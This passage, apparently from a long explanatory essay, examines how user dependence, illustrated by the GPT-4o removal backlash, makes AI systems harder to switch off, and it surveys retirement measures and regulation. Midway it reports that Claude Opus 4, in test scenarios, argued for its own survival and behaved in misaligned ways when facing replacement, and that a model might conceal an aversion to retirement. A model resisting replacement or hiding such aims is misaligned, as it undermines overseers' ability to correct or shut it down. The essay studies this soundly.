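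He returned to the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has destroyed its machinery. In *The Machines* (Standard Ebooks edition), the narrator translates the treatise that persuaded the country to do this. Its fictional author warns that the population has grown because of steam engines, so suddenly withdrawing steam power would be like doubling the number of people with no extra food, rather than returning to life before steam. On this view, removing a machine does harm because people find it useful, and the harm grows the longer they use it.

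The treatise also describes an engine driver who can stop his train "at any moment that he pleases". In practice he stops only where his employers have told him to, because they provide his food and warmth, or when something blocks the line. Butler was making a point about free will, but it fits OpenAI's position in August 2025 fairly well. The company could have kept GPT-4o out of ChatGPT, but within about a day it no longer wanted to. Still, the Erewhonians do destroy their machines, so even in Butler's story dependence can be overcome.

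In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener thought people dismissed Butler too easily. They assumed that humans can always interfere with a machine they made, which is close to the switch-off objection. Wiener replied that if a machine works faster than its operators can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

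That argument is about noticing faults, though people sometimes wrongly cite it as one about dependence. The two problems make each other worse. The longer an operator fails to notice a fault, the more people come to depend on the faulty system. By the time the April 2025 update drew wide attention to GPT-4o's flattery, many users were already attached to the model.

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, came closer to Butler's point in 1976. In a passage quoted by the online magazine Edge, he wrote that a computer becomes indispensable once nobody can take it out of a structure without "fatally impairing the whole structure". He called this almost a tautology, but it is a helpful one. By this definition, indispensability depends on what people have built around the computer, not on how clever it is, so a simple payroll program can be harder to switch off than an advanced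 chatbot.

In a 2015 talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, transcribed on Amara, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave two reasons why people might not be able to simply shut off a dangerous AI system. The first was that they might have grown dependent on it, and he asked where the off switch to the internet was. The second was that a superintelligent system would be an adversary able to plan around threats, as humans were for chimpanzees and Neanderthals. The GPT-4o episode is an example of dependence, which Bostrom discussed for about eight seconds, compared with nearly two minutes on the second reason.

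### Gradual disempowerment and the "governance window"

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), published seven months before the backlash, develops the dependence argument at length. It argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI seeks power. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought. As AI replaces that work, the second reason weakens.

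Several pressures then make AI systems harder to switch off. A firm that keeps humans in charge of its decisions loses business to one that doesn't. People who expect a skill to be automated stop learning it, which makes the AI harder to replace later. Companies that profit from AI spend some of their profits to influence policy. Each step can look sensible to the person taking it, so there may never be an obvious time to switch the AI off.

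Kulveit and colleagues also apply this to companionship. Most people can't get limitless affection and patience from other humans, but AI can supply both cheaply. They also note that some people were already trying, in their own interest, to reduce the stigma against relationships with AI. Some #Keep4o campaigners later demanded that this stigma be reduced.

The August backlash fits part of the account. Users put pressure on a company for their own reasons, and the outcome favored the model without the model planning it. But there is little sign of the account's main mechanism, in which competitors displace whoever holds back, because OpenAI gave in to its customers before a rival had time to take them. OpenAI's October memo setting a target for daily use is a better example of that mechanism.

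*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Kasirzadeh, finding that accounts like these assume, openly or not, that technological progress continues without interruption. Switching AI systems off would be an interruption, so *Gradual Disempowerment* partly takes for granted that nobody would decide to do it and can't serve as independent proof of that.

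Naito bases the argument on GPT-4o. He argues that users' attachment to a model shortens its "governance window", the period in which companies and regulators can still effectively change or withdraw it. Companies may then keep old models, including ones with known safety problems, for longer than is technically sensible. He compares four changes: safety filters on the image generator Stable Diffusion, Replika's restrictions of 2023, the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and the replacement of GPT-4o. In his reading, the backlash was worse where users were more attached and the change was harder to reverse.

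That comparison is only illustrative. Naito rated the four cases himself, without measuring how severe each backlash was, and GPT-4o's removal was very easy to reverse. The 150 posts he analyzed, from two days in August, show that users were distressed but not that OpenAI had lost the ability to act, and it removed the model for good six months later. Naito's evidence is consistent with attachment making a removal harder, but the window he describes had not closed.

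### The operator's comparison

Suppose an operator has switched off a system that it suspects is dangerous, and customers want it back. Let *p* be the probability that the system would cause serious harm if it ran for another year, *H* the size of that harm, and *C* the cost of doing without the system for that year. The operator should keep it off if

*p* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 2% chance of causing $5 billion in harm. The expected harm is 0.02 × $5 billion, or $100 million. Soon after launch, few people rely on the system, and losing it would cost $40 million. Two years later, businesses have reorganized around it and many users confide in it every day, so losing it would cost $250 million.

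| | Few people depend on it | Many people depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious harm (*p*) | 2% | 2% |
| Size of the harm (*H*) | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected harm (*p* × *H*) | $100 million | $100 million |
| Cost of losing the system (*C*) | $40 million | $250 million |
| Better choice | Keep it off | Switch it back on |
| Lowest *p* that justifies keeping it off (*C* ÷ *H*) | 0.8% | 5% |

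The system is equally dangerous in both columns, so dependence alone has reversed the choice. The probability of harm must now be about six times as high to justify keeping the system off. On these numbers, switching it back on isn't foolish or greedy. If the $250 million counts real losses to people, it is the right decision, so the problem is hard to solve by asking companies to be braver.

A company's losses can also differ from society's, because much of the harm may fall on strangers while lost subscriptions fall on the company. If the operator expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, its expected loss is $10 million. It would then restore the system even in the first column, where society would be better off without it.

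Dependence of this size would hardly affect the decision if the potential harm were catastrophic. If the harm were $1 trillion, a probability of one in 4,000 would be enough to justify keeping the system off at a cost of $250 million. But the operator has to believe that probability, which can only be estimated. Engineers will disagree about it, a company facing a large loss has a motive to accept the lowest estimate, and devoted users will say the system has only ever helped them. Dependence may therefore do more damage by distorting the estimate of *p* than by raising *C*.

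Companies may also be more likely to restore models with devoted users, so the systems still running could end up being those that are hardest to give up.

### Objections to learning anything from GPT-4o

The removal of GPT-4o was a product change and not an emergency, so it may be a poor guide to how a company would act in one. OpenAI stood to gain a simpler menu, so fairly little pressure was enough to change its mind. Platformer concluded from the backlash that AI companies should not cut off models without warning, except when there is a risk of catastrophic harm. Most people would probably accept that exception. A company that thought its model was about to help someone build a biological weapon would very likely keep it off despite a backlash.

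When OpenAI restored GPT-4o to all paying users, it already knew that the model sometimes missed signs of delusion or dependency. The episode is therefore better evidence of how an operator would treat a known but moderate harm that affects a minority. It provides little evidence of how an operator would treat an obvious emergency, but few dangers are obvious at the start, and a more serious problem might first appear as a moderate harm like this one.

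Operators do sometimes act against the wishes of attached users when the harm becomes visible. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* recounts that Character.ai, a company whose chatbots play characters, barred users under 18 in October 2025, but only after teenagers had died by suicide and lawsuits alleged that its chatbots had contributed.

OpenAI withdrew the flattering update of April 2025 for bad behavior and never brought it back, but this supports the switch-off objection less than it seems to. The update had lasted only days and the loudest users wanted it gone, so it fits the first column of the table, where hardly anyone depends on the system. Even then, OpenAI went back only one version, because going back further would have meant losing something useful.

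Restoring GPT-4o was cheap, so OpenAI's decision can't show how much a company would spend to please attached users. But a company that has kept a model's weights and has spare chips can usually restart the model for far less than it spent building it. A demolished factory, by contrast, stays closed partly because rebuilding it is expensive. Whether a model stays off therefore depends much more on the operator's continued willingness to leave it off.

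The second removal, in February, held despite a louder campaign. This is strong evidence against the claim that attachment makes a model impossible to remove. It is weaker evidence that an operator could remove a model in an emergency, because few people still chose GPT-4o by then. An operator that discovered a danger in a popular default model would have to remove it while dependence was near its peak. OpenAI also only removed GPT-4o in February and did not shut it down.

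### Users' objections as a check on the company

The protesting users had a case of their own, which the switch-off argument can obscure. #keep4o (2026) set it out in a press release on 10 February, three days before the second removal. The group demanded renewed access, the release of the affected models' text-only weights, and a signed public apology. It accused OpenAI of making false promises about the models' future to protect its holiday-season revenue, secretly switching users to a "safety model", and tolerating employees who publicly mocked vulnerable people.

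The campaigners made the accusation about motives, and the public statements by Altman and Turley don't prove it. But customers who had been promised "plenty of notice" and got 15 days were entitled to complain. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, reporting on Lai's study, says the forced switch, more than attachment alone, was the main cause of the collective protest. The evidence for that ranking is thin, but if that ranking is right, part of the harm to OpenAI from the August removal came from how it treated people, regardless of how much they depended on the model.

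Kulveit and colleagues give another reason to take the protest seriously. They count boycotts and values-based buying among the ways people keep an economy aligned with human interests. A company that had learned to ignore its users would be better at keeping a dangerous model off, but also better at keeping a bad one running despite complaints. In April 2025, users made GPT-4o's flattery impossible to overlook. Ignoring complaints would therefore strengthen the last premise of the switch-off objection but weaken the first.

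Even if the users were right and every complaint was honest, a company that decides by the volume of complaints will give almost full weight to what users lose when it removes a model and hardly any to the harm expected from keeping it. Users who lose a model know it the same day and can write to the chief executive, while people the model would have harmed the next year don't know who they are, so they post nothing.

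### Companions, hospitals and governments

The August removal was a poor test of how much institutions depend on AI because OpenAI largely left big organizations' and developers' access in place. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* (artificial general intelligence) nevertheless treated the launch as a warning about overreliance. It noted that OpenAI was marketing ChatGPT to businesses and government agencies as an essential tool, and called for a federal board with the power to pause or recall dangerous systems.

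Emotional attachment to a model is harder to satisfy with a substitute than a practical need is. A hospital can use any system that reads scans accurately, but someone who loves a particular companion may reject a better model because it is a different one. Even so, a company can refuse a grieving user and continue operating, as OpenAI did in February. The user's loss is real, but it mostly affects her and the people close to her.

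Butler's point about steam also applies to a single hospital, where losing an AI system that the staff rely on affects people who never chose to use it. A hospital with 400 scans to read each day might once have employed eight radiologists who could each read 50, then bought an AI system and kept three of them. If the operator withdrew the system overnight, the three could read 150 scans a day, and the backlog would grow by 250 a day. After two weeks, 3,500 scans would be waiting, and some of them would show cancers. Hiring five radiologists would take months, and longer if young doctors had stopped training for the job because they expected AI to do it.

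Most people's grief probably eases with time, although nobody has measured how long it lasted for GPT-4o, whereas the hospital's backlog gets worse every day. Institutions can prepare for a shutdown if they have notice, but an urgent danger may leave no time for it. In an emergency, the dependence of hospitals and firms would therefore be considerably harder to overcome than attachment like that of GPT-4o's users.

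Switching off an AI system may be harder still when the decision falls to a government that relies on it. In August 2025, the people who depended on GPT-4o were not the people who decided its future. A government that used an AI system to collect its taxes or run its defenses would cripple itself by switching the system off. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between countries to push states toward such reliance. Two rivals might both be safer with their systems off, but neither would want to be the only one to turn them off, because it would lose the use of its own systems while its rival gained an advantage.

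A government can also depend on a system that another country controls. Zvi mentions that the AI Kill Switch Act came a day after reports that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, was telling diplomats to play down talk of an American "tech kill switch". He presumably did so because a switch that may reassure Americans worries foreign governments, who dislike the thought that Washington could cut them off.

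States have given up important technologies before. Russell notes that Italy abandoned nuclear power in 1990, after the Chernobyl disaster, and that from 1991 to 2010 the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the earlier rate. It took a disaster to prompt this, and the choice was much easier than switching off AI would be for a hospital with no radiologists left, because other power stations can produce the same electricity.

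If hospitals, employers and ministries could not function without an AI system, users' attachment to it could still matter, because it would lead members of the public to oppose switching it off too. Those institutions would be far more powerful allies than annoyed customers, the only allies that people who loved GPT-4o had in August 2025.

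## Ways to retire a model that people depend on

Jaime Banks, who studied the closure of the companion app Soulmate, called for "designing for exit", or planning for how people will part from an AI companion. Lai extends the idea to general assistants such as ChatGPT. Companies could offer an archive, let users keep an old model for a while, or help them carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Based on the #Keep4o posts, Lai expects users with such options to protest less, but the study did not test this.

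Retirement here means a planned removal or shutdown. Six measures could make a retirement easier to bear, and each also affects how easily a company can switch the model off.

| Measure | What users get | Effect on switching the model off |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Time to adapt | Delays it |
| Preserving the weights | A chance that the model will return | Access can still end, but never for certain |
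| Continued access | The model itself, for longer | Postpones it and gives dependence more time |
| Carrying memory and style over | A more familiar successor | Makes one model easier to remove, but not the whole service |
| Releasing the weights | A copy that the company can't take away | Makes a full shutdown impossible to enforce |
| Training models to invite less attachment | Less to lose | Makes it easier, if done early enough |

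### Advance notice

OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's second removal and has given them longer since. On 28 May 2026, it announced that GPT-4.5 would leave ChatGPT in 30 days and o3 in 90. It gave limited use as the reason for both and did not explain why o3's users got three times as long. Its release notes record the removal of GPT-5.1 only on the day it happened, 11 March, exactly three months after GPT-5.2 came out. The timing suggests a planned transition period.

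Developers get more time than ChatGPT users. GPT-5.1 lasted 119 days in ChatGPT, from 12 November 2025, but it will stay in the API until 1 April 2027, a date OpenAI announced six months ahead.

Anthropic promises developers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. Its *Model deprecations* page also gives a date before which it does not expect to retire each current model, usually a year after release, so customers know from the first day roughly how long they can count on a model.

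| Claude model | Announcement | Retirement | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 days |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 28 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 114 days |
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 days |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 61 days |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days |
| Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |

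Every notice since December 2025 has been within two days of the minimum.

Advance notice probably helps people who use a model for work more than people who love it, because another month won't change the mind of someone who believes the model has no equivalent. In Wu's sample, 48% of the posts that asked for a fairer transition also argued that GPT-4o had no equivalent alternative.

A notice period also keeps a harmful model running longer. In the earlier example of a system with an expected harm of $100 million a year, 60 days of notice would add about $16 million in expected harm, and six months about $50 million. An orderly transition may justify that added harm, but the company should include it in its decision.

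### Preserved weights and retirement interviews

On 4 November 2025, three months after the backlash over GPT-4o, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of future models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives four reasons for handling retirement more carefully. Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable, researchers still have much to learn from old models, and some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. The fourth and most speculative reason is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

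In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence, especially if its replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it no other option, it engaged in what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors". Anthropic thinks the remedy is partly to train models to accept retirement more calmly, and partly to retire them in ways they are less likely to find threatening.

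The company also promised to interview each model when it retires it and to record any preferences it expresses about the development and use of future models, but did not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardize the interviews and to give more support to users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a trial support page for people moving between models.

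Storing weights is cheap, as Anthropic acknowledges. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz called Anthropic's promises excellent first steps that went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, but he also wanted practical ways to preserve some access. 量子位 suggested that OpenAI learn from Anthropic. OpenAI had not answered the campaigners who asked it to promise not to delete GPT-4o.

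Storing a retired model's weights does little for someone who misses it as a companion, because that person still can't talk to it. It may even prolong the distress, since Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who thought a loss was reversible kept trying to undo it.

Anthropic's promise to keep copies of all its publicly released models has no stated exception for one that proves dangerous. A company may be more willing to switch off a model on thin evidence of danger if it can bring the model back. But a thief could steal the stored copy of a dangerous model, or later management could restart it.

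The interviews are hard to interpret. Anthropic itself warns that a model's answers can depend on the context and on how much the model trusts the company. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) presents evidence that many older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and that newer ones are much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company in ways that damage them. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic trained them to be calmer about retirement, as it had said it wanted to. A model's statements about its own retirement could fit either explanation. The difference matters to anyone who may have to switch a model off, because a model that has only learned not to mention an aversion could still act on it.

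### Continued access, and why it is hard to end

Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. The company retired it on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, everyone who pays for the Claude app can still use it, and developers can apply for access, which the company intended to grant liberally.

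In its interview, Opus 3 said it was at peace with its retirement and wanted to keep sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works". Anthropic suggested a blog and planned to publish an essay a week for at least three months. Staff review the essays and post them by hand but do not edit them. This request was easy to grant and left the company in full control. A request to stay in service would be more serious, and Anthropic has not promised to grant one.

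Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers loved it. The company praised the model's honesty, its emotional sensitivity and its "uncanny understanding of user interests". Opus 3 is therefore a clearer case than GPT-4o of a model kept available because people were attached to it. Anthropic has made no general promise to do the same for other models, and it has retired seven more since. Its list of retirements shows no exceptions for those seven, but it doesn't show the one for Opus 3 either.

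The main obstacle is cost, which Anthropic says rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. In early December 2026, it listed 18 models as still running. On that basis, adding back the seven would raise the cost of keeping models available by nearly 40%.

OpenAI offers large organizations a more limited option. Administrators of Enterprise and Edu workspaces can turn on older models for "a limited transition period" while staff finish projects or adapt their tools. But OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lists GPT-4o as available just after stating that OpenAI has retired it, which makes a transition harder to plan.

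Continued access spares people a sudden loss, but it also lets them go on depending on the model and lets others start. Suppose 1,000 people are attached to an old model, and a tenth of those still attached move on each month. After a year, 282 remain. If the company also offers the model to new customers, and 50 of them become attached each month, 641 people are attached after a year. The number eventually levels off at 500, so however long the company waited, retiring the model would still upset people.

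A company that intends to end access eventually should therefore close the model to newcomers and set an end date at the start. OpenAI did neither when it restored GPT-4o in August 2025. Anthropic has not closed Opus 3 to new subscribers either, and it announced no end date. That may not matter much for a model the company considers safe, but it would be a mistake for one known to harm some of its users.

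### Carrying memory and style over

When OpenAI removes a model from ChatGPT, it moves existing conversations and custom GPTs to a successor. OpenAI now sends old GPT-4o chats to GPT-5.3 Instant and to the Thinking and Pro versions of GPT-5.4. Users keep their history and can adjust the new model's tone.

But a successor's style can change too. On 22 January 2026, a week before announcing GPT-4o's removal, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. On 10 February, three days before the removal, it updated the model again to be "more measured and grounded in tone". A GPT-4o user who tried GPT-5.2 in late January and found it acceptable would have had a noticeably different model by the time GPT-4o was removed.

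Wu distinguishes technical succession, in which a newer version takes over, from a replacement that works for the user. A new model can score higher on every test and still not work for someone who formed habits around how the old one behaved. Wu recommends that companies plan for a model's retirement and also disclose major changes while it is still in service.

Carrying things over is most likely to help users who see their companion as separate from the model that runs it, but it can't help someone who believes, as Rui's user did, that only GPT-4o could be Rui.

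A user whose companion has survived five changes of model may accept a sixth without complaint, which makes each model easier to remove. But that user also has years of shared history on one company's servers, and so has much more to lose if the whole service has to close. Letting users export their history in a form that other companies' models can read would reduce this risk, although a company has little commercial reason to make leaving easy.

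### Releasing the weights

Campaigners who wanted OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights argued more from principle than from attachment. Of the 976 posts in Wu's sample that demanded long-term preservation or independent use, 27% appealed to wider social values, 26% to users' rights and 15% to trust or a relationship. Among posts that asked for access, 25% appealed to trust or a relationship.

Releasing a model's weights settles the dispute between a company and its attached users, because the company can no longer take the model away. It also means the company can't enforce a shutdown. If researchers later found that GPT-4o encouraged delusions in some users, OpenAI could publish a warning or a corrected version, but it couldn't make anyone install the corrected version. The released model would also lack one of ChatGPT's safeguards, because the software that moved sensitive conversations from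 GPT-4o to another model is not part of the weights.

A company's general position on open models doesn't predict what it will do with a retired one. In July 2026, 25 companies signed an open letter defending open-weight AI, and OpenAI signed a few days later. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic was then the only major AI company that had not signed. Yet OpenAI has not released GPT-4o, and it was Anthropic that promised to preserve its old weights.

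### Training models to invite less attachment

A company can also try to prevent users from becoming dependent on a model. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec. The section discourages language that could add to a user's isolation or emotional reliance, even if the user sees the model as a companion. OpenAI placed it at the "root" level, the highest in the Spec, so no instruction in a conversation can override it. In principle, the developer of a companion app therefore can't make OpenAI's models discourage users from seeing their friends.

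In March 2026, OpenAI also updated GPT-5.3 Instant to end fewer replies with teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which give people a reason to send another message.

OpenAI's tests suggest that training can change how a model responds to signs of unhealthy attachment. They don't show that people become less attached over months of use, which is what matters when the model is later removed. The company has a reason not to take such training too far, since it found in 2025 that its safer model was not connecting with users.

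Of the six measures, only this one reduces dependence before a company needs to switch anything off. It disadvantages people who benefit from a warm chatbot and would never have come to harm. It also comes too late for those who are already attached, and a colder version of a companion they love may feel like another loss.

### What the law requires

China regulates this kind of dependence directly. Five government agencies issued rules on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They cover services that offer the public continuous emotional interaction while imitating a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation by the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所. The December 2025 draft, 国家互联网信息办公室's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), did not require the interaction to be continuous,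 so the final definition looks narrower.

China's rules already require such services to limit dependence. The law firm Latham & Watkins highlights the rules' requirements on emotional dependency, addiction and the protection of minors, but not how a provider should end a service.

The first visible effect of China's AI companion rules was the kind of sudden loss that designing for exit should prevent. On the day the rules took effect, China's two largest AI platforms shut down customized personas that millions of users had built relationships with, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. Users had ten days' notice, five fewer than OpenAI gave for GPT-4o. The platforms announced the closures before the rules applied, so the ten days don't show how much notice the rules would require.

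New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, 辛 (2026) compares both with China's draft and interprets the American laws as treating AI as a neutral tool, leaving users to decide how close they want to be to it, and intervening only against extreme outcomes such as suicide and self-harm. If that is right, neither law limits dependence as such or specifies how a company must end a service. The notice periods that OpenAI and Anthropic publish are their own policies, and OpenAI has already given less notice than its stated minimum for the last GPT-4o snapshots.

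### When there is no time for notice

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw its most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without notice. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, it received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company was disabling both models for every customer. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not demand a general shutdown, but Anthropic cut everyone off to be sure of complying.

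In its letter, the government cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed that the concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It had seen the technique used to find only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. It objected that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but it obeyed. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and it restored access to Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported.

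This case shows that a government can force an unwilling company to withdraw a leading model within hours. It shows much less about dependence, because Fable 5 was apparently only three days old, judging by the earliest retirement date on Anthropic's list, and the company's other models kept running. OpenAI has also withdrawn new versions quickly. It pulled the flattering GPT-4o update after about five days, and in June 2025 it withdrew a new o4-mini snapshot in less than a week because its monitoring tools were flagging more content. None of these versions had been available long enough for many people to come to depend on it.

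In an emergency involving an older and more popular model, a company could not offer notice or continued access. OpenAI's policy for developers already allows shorter notice when safety requires it. The company would have to rely on what it had prepared, such as a substitute model already running and a support page already written. It could find gaps in these preparations beforehand by switching the model off for one announced day a year and seeing which customers could not cope. It could also let users download their conversations and saved memories at any time, so they would not have to ask for them on the day the model disappeared.
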